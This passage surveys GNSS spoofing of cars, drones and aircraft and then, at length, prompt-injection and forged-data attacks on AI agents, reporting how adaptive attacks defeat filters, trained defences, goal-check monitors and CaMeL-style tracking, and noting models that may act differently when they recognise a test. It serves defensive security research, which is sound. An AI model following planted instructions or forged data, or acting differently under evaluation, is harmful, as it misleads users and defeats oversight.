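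In one recording, random false positions took the car off the road in 3.7% of attempts, while an attack designed to exploit the moments when the fusion software was vulnerable succeeded in 98%. Testing with random errors alone would have made the software look much safer than it was.

Across six recordings, the adapted attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts if it could continue for two minutes. That figure uses the settings found afterwards to work best on each recording. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings using other recordings, the average success rate was about 84%, which is a fairer estimate of what an attacker could expect.

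The researchers changed recorded GPS positions and ran simulations rather than spoofing a real self-driving car. Apollo was the only production-grade fusion software they could obtain, and they could not tell whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. The study is good evidence that fusion can fail in this way, but it does not show how vulnerable today's cars are.

An AI agent could make a similar mistake, though this is an inference from the driving research. If an agent accepts a false page early in a task, when it has little other information, it might later dismiss accurate pages because they disagree with the first one. The agent would reduce that risk by comparing each new source with the original evidence as well as its current conclusion.

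### Adding a camera as an independent check

The 2020 study suggested several remedies, including better spoofing detection, more accurate LiDAR and an independent safeguard such as a camera that follows lane markings. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built the camera check. It compares the camera's measurement of the car's sideways position in its lane with the position from the fusion software. If the two differ too much, the car stops in its lane.

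The check keeps a running total of past disagreement, S, and raises an alarm when

S + |D_fusion − D_camera| − b ≥ τ

Here D is the car's distance from the centre of the lane according to each source, b is an allowance for normal error and τ is the alarm threshold. The running total lets the check detect a small error that persists.

On recorded drives, the check detected every instance of the 2020 attack and raised no false alarms. The researchers also tested it on a full-size vehicle chassis in a car park, at up to 4 metres a second. With the check, the vehicle strayed by no more than 36 cm on average and stopped close to the centre of its lane. Without it, the vehicle strayed by more than two metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. But they put the false positions directly into the software and took the lane positions from a map instead of the camera. The car-park test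 shows that the vehicle could respond safely to an alarm, but not that the camera would work under real spoofing.

Shen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knew the detection method, its thresholds and where the camera would make errors. With an accurate camera, such an attacker could push the car up to 0.7 metres off course without an alarm, about enough to touch the edge of the lane. With rare, large camera errors, the figure rose to 1.29 metres. The researchers consider the defence effective because the attack needed 1.3 metres to succeed on a local road. But that margin is only one centimetre, and the 2020 study had put the distance needed to leave the road at just over 0.9 metres. The defence limits such an attacker, but it may not keep every car on the road.

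In a further test, Shen and colleagues simulated an attack on the camera by adding errors that a deceptive patch on the road could cause. The car strayed by only 8 cm on average, because the software gave less weight to whichever source would cause the larger deviation. They did not test simultaneous attacks on the camera and the fusion software, which they argue would be very hard to coordinate because nobody can predict when the fusion will be vulnerable. That is plausible for the 2020 attack, but a better attack could overcome this difficulty.

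Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, also compare GPS with a camera and a detailed map. After their system detects an attack, it tries to correct the car's position. They tested it in a simulator and on public driving data. The 2020 study had warned that correcting the position also requires fusing sensor data, so it could suffer from the same take-over effect. Stopping the car instead avoids that problem but is dangerous in a motorway lane.

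### Spoofed drones and the value of a true heading

In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied how current spoofing patterns might affect drones. The most common moving pattern makes a receiver appear to travel in a circle. The researchers used a flight model of an F-16 fighter in place of a drone and varied which inputs (horizontal position, velocity, heading or altitude) came from the false signals.

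When the false track was a circle or a polygon, the only aircraft that crashed were those calculating their heading from satellite positions rather than getting it from an independent source. A likely explanation is that a circular false track makes the calculated heading turn continuously, so the autopilot tries to correct a turn that isn't happening. With one circle, aircraft crashed after 56 to 207 seconds, depending on where the false track was.

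An independent heading source does not correct a false position, so an aircraft could stay in the air and still fly to the wrong place. This result can help a designer decide which sensor to keep independent, but it does not provide a complete defence.

The simulation also differed from a real drone flight in several ways. An F-16 cruises at about 930 km/h, so the researchers had to make the false tracks faster than those they had observed, some of which moved at only 70 to 200 km/h. The simulated sensors had no errors, fusion or cross-checks, and the signals switched from true to false completely and immediately. The false tracks followed fixed patterns and did not respond to the aircraft. The crash times are therefore weak evidence about a real drone, and the tests do not show whether an independent heading would be enough against an attacker who adapted to it.

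### What pilots noticed and what they switched off

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, tested how 30 pilots with Airbus A320 experience reacted to false cockpit data in a flight simulator. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights, with false data from a different system each time: the ground proximity warning system, the collision avoidance system and the radio guidance for landing. The study didn't include false ADS-B reports or GNSS positions, but all three systems depend on radio signals that an attacker could imitate.

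The false terrain warning sounded when the aircraft was about 500 feet above the ground, coming in to land. Twenty pilots broke off the landing and climbed, and they generally described this as an automatic reaction. The other ten landed. When the warning sounded again on the next approach, 11 of the 20 switched the warning system off and eight landed despite the warning. In total, 12 pilots switched the system off during the flight, and none of them would have trusted it later in that flight.

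The collision alerts were more disruptive because they kept coming. When the collision-avoidance system orders a climb or descent, pilots must normally respond within seconds. The pilots in the experiment dealt with an average of 4.5 false orders before switching the system to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no orders. Of the 30 pilots, 26 reduced the alerts, and 11 of those put the system on standby. Three others suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to reduce them. The last pilot didn't know that the reduced mode was available.

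In 23 of the 60 flights with false warnings, the pilot disabled one of the aircraft's safety systems. The repeated false alarms gave pilots a good reason to do this, so the attacker did not have to disable anything. Smith and colleagues did not follow the false alarms with a real hazard, so they could not measure how often a pilot would have missed a warning that mattered.

The false landing guidance was harder to notice. It led the aircraft towards a point about 2 km beyond the normal touchdown area, so the aircraft was roughly 107 metres too high. Lights beside the runway gave pilots an independent visual check on their approach angle. Twenty-six pilots broke off the first landing, at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to land. Some pilots said bad weather would have made the attack harder to handle.

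The 26 pilots then chose five ways to make another approach. Nine used satellite navigation, eight kept the sideways part of the radio guidance, six flew visually, two relied on directions from radar controllers and one used another radio beacon. Satellite navigation was a reasonable choice in the simulator because only the landing guidance was false. If the attacker had also spoofed the satellite signals, those nine pilots would have switched from one false signal to another.

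After each flight, the pilots answered questions about it. The table gives the number out of 30 for each answer.

| False data | At least some distrust of the system | Felt the aircraft was less safe | Would act the same in a real aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 29 | 14 | 27 |
| Collision alerts | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Landing guidance | 23 | 19 | 28 |

Some pilots correctly attributed the faulty landing guidance to equipment at the airport and kept trusting their own aircraft. This was a better judgement than general suspicion, because they knew which instruments they could still use.

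The pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them suspicious sooner than on an ordinary flight. The simulator ran on two gaming computers with general-purpose controls. Pilots flew without a second pilot, although the experimenter gave limited help. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of reaction airlines should expect than to how common each would be. The same experimenter conducted the interviews, so some answers may have been more favourable than anonymous ones.

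False alarms could have a similar effect on people who use AI agents, though Smith and colleagues did not study this. If an agent warns its user and asks for confirmation before every suspicious-looking action, an attacker could plant harmless text that triggers the warning repeatedly, until the user approves everything without reading it or turns the warnings off. An operator who tests such a warning should therefore measure what users do after the tenth false alarm as well as the first.

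Smith and colleagues recommend simulator training, and 28 of the 30 pilots thought it would be valuable. Some also cautioned that badly designed training could teach pilots to ignore or distrust systems they need.

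## Experiments on agents facing injected instructions

Few of the radio experiments included an attacker who shaped false signals to beat a particular defence. Most tests of AI agents also lacked an attacker who adapted to the defence. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences using methods adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through.

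### How an injection test works

Researchers test instruction injection by giving an agent a task from a user and planting an attacker's conflicting instructions in the material its tools return. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, set in simulated banking, messaging, office and travel applications. In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments, and the calendar tool returns them, including one entry that contains the attacker's instruction to forward a private email.

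A program can score the test by checking the agent's tool calls, because one sequence of calls would complete the user's task and another would complete the attacker's. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful if the agent's calls match the attacker's sequence. AgentDojo checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, so an attack also counts as successful if the agent completes both tasks.

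The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without a measure of usefulness, normally the share of user tasks the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing has a perfect security score. Knowing whether the agent could have done what the attacker wanted also helps, because a weak model can look safer than it is. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that their small model could achieve only three of six attack goals in the office application even when asked directly.

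### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo use a fixed set of planted texts. A defence trained on these texts or similar ones may do well because it has learned to recognise them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that success on a fixed benchmark therefore gives false confidence, since real attackers can write new texts. The neural network that missed most played-back radio recordings until it had trained on some had the same problem.

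Ji and colleagues defend fixed templates as a starting point, arguing that real-world attackers usually have little computing power and don't know how the target system works. That is a fair description of someone who plants the same sentence on thousands of web pages, but it is less true of someone trying to divert a large company's payments, who has good reason to spend weeks on one agent. Once an attacker has found wording that works, others can also copy it with almost no effort.

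Even a strong adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues say that evidence for a defence should come from trying as hard as possible to break it and failing. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues used software that generated an attack text, tested it on the defended model, and revised it based on the response. Some versions used the model's internal calculations, some trained a second language model to write attacks, and others kept the most promising texts and varied them. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences by hand.

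Two of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The adapted attacks succeeded against them at least 96% of the time. The other ten were designed to stop prompt injection, and the table gives attack success rates for five of them. The two "near zero" entries come from Narisetty and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
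|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart from outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training teaches the model to ignore planted instructions | Near zero | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% |
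| PromptGuard | A separate model screens text for injections | Near zero | Over 90% |

StruQ and MetaSecAlign are defences that use many examples of planted instructions to train a model to carry on with the user's task. Most of the successful attacks on this kind of defence imitated messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training gave image models meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against those kinds of attack.

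Besides PromptGuard, Nasr and colleagues tested three other input filters: Protect AI's detector, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the first two and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the texts that passed didn't look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's task as a company procedure or as a step the agent had to complete before the user's request. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block more legitimate messages, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Setting the alarm threshold for an aircraft's reported position involves the same trade-off.

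Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop some careless attackers.

The last two defences relied on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a model the outside text along with a secret key, and asks it to ignore the text and repeat the key. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. Its developers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks, but the adapted attacks got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, they probably come from the planted text, not the user.

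Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they did. Keeping the defense secret therefore helped, but far too little to rely on. Secrecy also tends not to last. Senn and colleagues, for example, learned which extra messages the aircraft-tracking systems used and imitated those too.

These rates are for attackers who had feedback, plenty of computing power and repeated chances to revise their text. In the filter tests, the attack software received the filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt was, which an outsider often can't get. A 95% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 95 out of 100 planted emails would take over an agent. The rates also can't be compared across defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for each. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

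Human attackers in the competition did not need all these advantages. On a selected set of scenarios, the search software succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them despite having only limited information. Because this result combines the efforts of a large crowd, it does not show how well a single attacker would be likely to do.

### Reasons for the failures

Ji and colleagues grouped the failures they observed under six root causes, two of which concern the judgement of language models. A model that checks for attacks can misjudge what it reads, and a model trained to resist some attacks may not resist others.

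The other four are weaknesses in the software and rules around the model. The rules may let the agent use a tool that its task doesn't require, such as sending email when the user only wanted a summary. They may let it use the right tool with the wrong details, such as making a payment to any account. The system may fail to keep planted text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. Finally, the rules may not cover the situation.

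To test the severity of these weaknesses, Ji and colleagues designed three attacks that exploited them. The first made the malicious action resemble something the task might need, which increased the success rate up to fourfold against some defences. The second was designed to deceive both the agent and the model checking it, and increased the rate nearly fivefold. The third exploited poor isolation and exposed a previously unknown vulnerability in one of the systems. These attacks depended more on understanding a design flaw than on a long automated search, unlike those of Nasr and colleagues.

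Moving a defence out of the model therefore still leaves room for mistakes, but mistakes in a written rule are much easier to correct than a trained model's poor judgement. For example, an operator can read a rule that permits payments to any account, see that it is too broad and narrow it.

### Checks on proposed actions

An action check examines what the agent is about to do, regardless of how persuasive a text is. Progent, one such system, sits between the agent and its tools. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and what details it may pass to them. Ordinary software compares every proposed call with these rules and blocks any that break them.

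Progent can use a language model to write those rules for each user request. By default, the model can also relax the rules as new information arrives, which helps when the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another tool. However, the new information may include planted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate the model that writes the rules instead of the one that carries out the task.

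Narisetty and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in three AgentDojo applications. They paired the first eight user tasks in each application with every attack task and ran everything three times. Their adapted attack presented the malicious action as harmless, necessary and already approved.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
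|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| **User tasks completed under attack** | | | |
| Banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Messaging | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Office | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the average success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better overall than the standard one. This result differs greatly from those of Nasr and colleagues, but the adapted attack was also much weaker than theirs. It was a single handwritten text, with no automated search to improve it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the instruction sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it.

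An attacker who knew both methods could choose the better one for each application. The average success rate, taking the higher figure in each row, would then be 4.8%, which is still low. In banking, the adapted attack did nearly twice as well as the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues treat that increase as noise, but at 1.8 percentage points it is larger than the standard deviation of either result (0.7 and 1.3 points). Three runs are too few to tell whether the increase is real.

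With Progent, the average share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office application, the undefended agent had already ignored all the planted instructions, so Progent prevented no attacks, but it still halved the number of completed tasks. Most of the office tasks only involved reading and summarising, whereas banking and messaging tasks required the agent to act.

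Some of this loss of usefulness may be due to the small model, which also wrote Progent's rules. Progent's developers used the larger GPT-4o and reported that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also tried to mislead the model that wrote the rules, and succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it. So a well-designed action check doesn't have to make an agent much less useful, although CaMeL, unlike Progent, requires developers to rebuild the agent.

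Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind and so has an interest in the result. But they describe their findings only as consistent with action checks being harder to defeat than filters, not as proof.

There is good reason to expect such a difference, because an attacker can get past a filter just by making text look harmless, but under a fixed rule must do harm through actions the rule permits. If the rule allows payments only to existing suppliers, no wording in an email can get anyone else paid, though an existing supplier could still try to get an invoice paid twice. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that stay entirely within the agent's permissions, and they name this as the next experiment.

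Some tasks can't be made safe by narrowing permissions, because the user wants the agent to act on outside text. If an agent is supposed to add any meeting request it receives to a calendar, a stranger's email has to be able to change the calendar. Systems such as CaMeL deal with this by asking the user to confirm the action, which helps only as long as the user keeps reading the confirmation prompts.

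### What developers report about newer models

Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were add-ons to models that are now old. Developers have trained newer models to resist injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release.

How often injected instructions succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

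Later Claude models did better in coding. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It also described the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to its predecessors'. Fable 5 is no longer the newest model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and its system card also has a section on injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

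TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, few attacks succeeded when they arrived directly in the chat, but more did when they came through tools and outside content. The second route is what matters for an agent reading an open channel. A developer could therefore truthfully report a very low success rate for injections in the chat, and an operator would learn little from it about the risk to such an agent.

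The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor benefits from showing that models are vulnerable, but if its claim is right, the other known benchmarks missed weaknesses that this one found.

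A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in all settings, and gives the model's awareness of evaluation as one reason for caution. Injection tests could have the same weakness, especially if the planted text resembles a well-known benchmark.

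### Many attempts and limited permissions

OpenAI has warned that prompt injection is unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). In response, the company trained a new model for its browser agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. The argument for doing both is that training makes successful attacks rare, while limited permissions reduce the harm when an attack succeeds.

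How rare they are depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 after one, ten and 100 attempts. These results, together with the Opus 4.6 figures for operating a computer, can be used to check the formula.

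| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success for 100 or more, probably because some scenarios are far easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because the attacker almost always succeeds in the first half of the scenarios and never in the second.

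This offers an operator only limited reassurance. A persistent attacker will almost certainly succeed if the agent's task is one of the vulnerable ones, and the operator can't tell from the average which tasks those are. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the first.

The calculation also shows why a success rate needs a clear definition. If Fable 5's 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula would give a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, every attempt would have failed in more than 99% of scenarios.

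Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the loss from each successful attack. Suppose a company's payment agent receives 200 malicious emails, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a false payment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, and the company should expect about two false payments. If each were for €150,000, the expected loss would be €300,000. A limit of €1,000 per payment would reduce it to €2,000.

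Better training that reduced the success rate to 0.1% would also help, cutting the expected loss under the same limit to €200. But the attacker could cancel this out by sending 2,000 emails instead of 200. A monthly cap of €3,000 on all the agent's payments would limit the month's losses to that amount however many emails arrived. The developers' argument is therefore sound for losses that an operator can cap, and most of the protection against a persistent attacker comes from the cap.

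If an agent can read a company's passwords and also send email, a single successful attack can do all the damage, and no spending limit will help. The operator would have to keep the passwords out of the agent's reach or stop it from sending anything to outsiders after it has read their messages.

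## Experiments on agents given forged or planted data

An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still pay a criminal if it takes the account number from a false invoice. Choi and colleagues tested one agent against both planted instructions and forged data. With no added defences, 0.2% of the instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the forged-data attacks. One defence stopped every forged-data attack by tracking where each piece of data came from, but the agent then completed little more than a third of its ordinary tasks.

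### How CaMeL tracks data

Data-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything computed from it. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, does this for AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts fit together:

1. The planner is a language model that reads only trusted text, chiefly the user's request. It writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything from outside.
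2. The quarantined model is a language model without tools. It reads untrusted content and extracts whatever the program needs, such as a date or a name. The planner never sees its answers.
3. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
4. The policy is a set of rules in ordinary code. Before each tool call, it checks the labels on the values involved and allows or blocks the call.

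The planner has already finished writing the program, so a planted instruction can't add a step to it. Untrusted data can still influence which branch runs, but only among those the planner wrote.

Labels combine cautiously. If a value z depends on x and y, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write its label as

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ gives the more restrictive combination of the two labels. Anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, the result is open only to people who may read both inputs. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla.

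### A payment to an account number from an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed this morning. The planner writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, and sends the money. The interpreter labels the values as it runs the program.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The request to pay the supplier | The user | Trusted |
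| The text of the email | Someone outside the company | Untrusted |
| The account number | The quarantined model, reading the email | Untrusted |
| The amount | The quarantined model, reading the email | Untrusted |

One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source, so the policy blocks the transfer.

In this case the email is genuine and the account number is correct. The policy blocks the payment anyway, because the label records only where the number came from. A false number in an attacker's email would have had the same label, and the policy would have blocked the payment at the same point.

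The operator can make the task possible by having the program take the number from the company's own supplier list, which is trusted because only the finance staff can edit it. The amount still has to come from the invoice, so the rule would need an exception, perhaps for amounts below €1,000. Someone has to write such exceptions for every tool and every kind of value, and a careless one can let an attack through.

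### Forged data against existing defences

Choi and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark, using 96 user tasks, 108 forged-data attacks that they wrote and 935 of the benchmark's instruction attacks. In the forged-data attacks, the planted text was disguised as something the agent had reason to trust, such as the name of a message's sender. They judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the agent's tool calls, the state of the simulated accounts and the final answer.

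The agent ran on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that OpenAI has since superseded. The table gives the success rate of the forged-data attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | A separate model screens text for injections | 50.0% |
| Goal check | A model compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
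| Planning first | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Software adds an unpredictable code to the name of each data field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without a policy | A quarantined model reads the data, but no rule checks the labels | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Rules check the labels on data | 23.1% |
| Sandboxing | Rules limit the agent's tools and what it may pass to them | 22.2% |
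| CaMeL, strict mode | Labels also follow decisions based on untrusted data | 0% |

Instruction attacks succeeded no more than 0.7% of the time in any of these set-ups. OpenAI's training had apparently dealt with these attacks already, although results from a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence about an adversary who adapts. The input filter flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 forgeries. With the filter in place, 54 forgeries succeeded, compared with 53 without it.

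Planning first helped only a little because the forgeries worked without changing the plan. The agent carried out its chosen steps with false values. A quarantined model on its own had a similar weakness because forged text could cause it to extract the wrong value. Sandboxing blocked a forgery only where a rule happened to restrict the falsified value.

Random field names work because an attacker can't copy a code they can't predict. The hidden markers that Chimera adds to a GPS ranging code rely on the same principle, though this comparison is an inference. Many of the forgeries that still worked added a false item to a list. If the user asked for the total of all transactions, for example, the agent included the false one even though its field names lacked the right code. The defence only slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 86.5% with no added defence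 to 83.3%.

Strict tracking stopped all 108 forgeries, but with it the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks. The strict mode probably accounts for part of the difference, but Choi and colleagues also used a different model and added a rule about which data could reach the agent's final answer.

None of the 108 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Choi and colleagues ran the same attacks against every defence, so an attacker who studied one of the weaker defences might succeed more often than the table shows.

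Other models shared GPT-5.2's weakness. In 157 separate test cases, Choi and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a set of records or a web page and asked a question about it. Forged data misled the models in 31% to 43% of attacks on structured records and in 33% to 100% of attacks on web pages. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The differences between the defences are more likely to last, because they depend mainly on what each defence checks.

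### Why a check on the agent's goal misses false facts

A goal check works well when planted text changes the agent's task. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to forward the whole mailbox, the action doesn't match the request. But if the user asked the agent to pay a supplier and the agent has a false account number for that supplier, the proposed payment still matches the request, so the check doesn't catch it.

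A goal check tests whether an action makes sense given the user's request and the context. An instruction attack usually produces an action that fits the request badly. A data attack changes the context, and the agent then chooses an action that fits both the request and the altered context. The model doing the check reads the same context, so it has no better information than the agent. It could detect the false number only by comparing it with a source outside that context, such as the supplier list.

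A monitor that checks only an aircraft's reported positions can miss GNSS spoofing for the same reason, though this parallel too is an inference.

The goal check approved the agent's actions in 94 of the 108 test attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14. In the other 13 it gave an unrelated reason, which could have misdirected the reviewer.

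Asking the user to confirm an action can fail in the same way. Choi and colleagues found working attacks on six real products, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These three asked for approval before running a command but justified it with reasoning based on the forged data. Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, asked for permission to click without saying what it would click. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

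A more useful request would show the value and its source, such as an account number taken from the body of an email. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using data-flow labels for this, because an attacker who can only write text can't alter them.

### Where the tracking stops

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses CaMeL to argue that data-flow tracking gives guarantees only for the flows it tracks. The 23.1% result for CaMeL's normal mode is an example. Choi and colleagues traced it to a programming error that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the figure reflects a faulty implementation rather than the design. They reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

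Labels can also fail to show that untrusted data influenced a decision. Suppose a program pays an invoice today if an email describes it as overdue, and takes the account number and amount from the company's own records. Every value in the payment is trusted, but a stranger's email determines whether the payment happens. Dongol shows that labels that track only data are not enough for some plans of this kind. To address this, CaMeL's strict mode labels the decision too, which is one reason it blocks so much.

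Passing work from one agent to another creates another weakness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the text lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next.

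The spoofed airliner in the earlier example shows a similar loss, though this is an inference. Its signed report had no label warning controllers that the position could have come from an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the new method. The last two figures are too close to show much benefit from the new method. The constructed attack is better evidence that the gap matters, because it shows what someone who knows about it can do. The new method made agents less useful, but only modestly so for the most capable models.

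Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a rule can check the recipient of a payment, but the effect of a click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a planner write a program with branches for everything it expected might appear on the screen. A quarantined model then identified from the screen which case applied. Planted text couldn't add new actions, but misleading content on a page could still cause the quarantined model to misidentify the case and send the program down the wrong branch.

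Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks. They compared the screenshot with the page's code, and they had an independent model verify the first model's answer. Attacks designed with these checks in mind got past both. The attacker controlled part of the page, so the screenshot and the code could both be misleading, and the independent model had to judge the same misleading page.

The planner-based agent was also much less useful. With a single attempt at each task, it completed 28% of the tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do. It completed 57% when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded.

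### Recovering the lost usefulness

Strict tracking blocks so many tasks because restrictive labels spread to later calls. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and reads an untrusted page on the fifth, everything it does afterward may depend on that page, so 16 of the 20 calls carry the restrictive label.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread in groups of agents without using language models. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to particular agents each reduced the number of calls with the restrictive label. Direct links between agents also helped because messages passed through fewer agents, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

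Even the best arrangement didn't prevent the loss. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. Their simulation tracked how labels spread by counting labelled calls, but it didn't measure how many tasks an agent would fail to finish.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established ways to make exceptions. Declassification permits the release of specified secret information. Endorsement, the one relevant to planted data, lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

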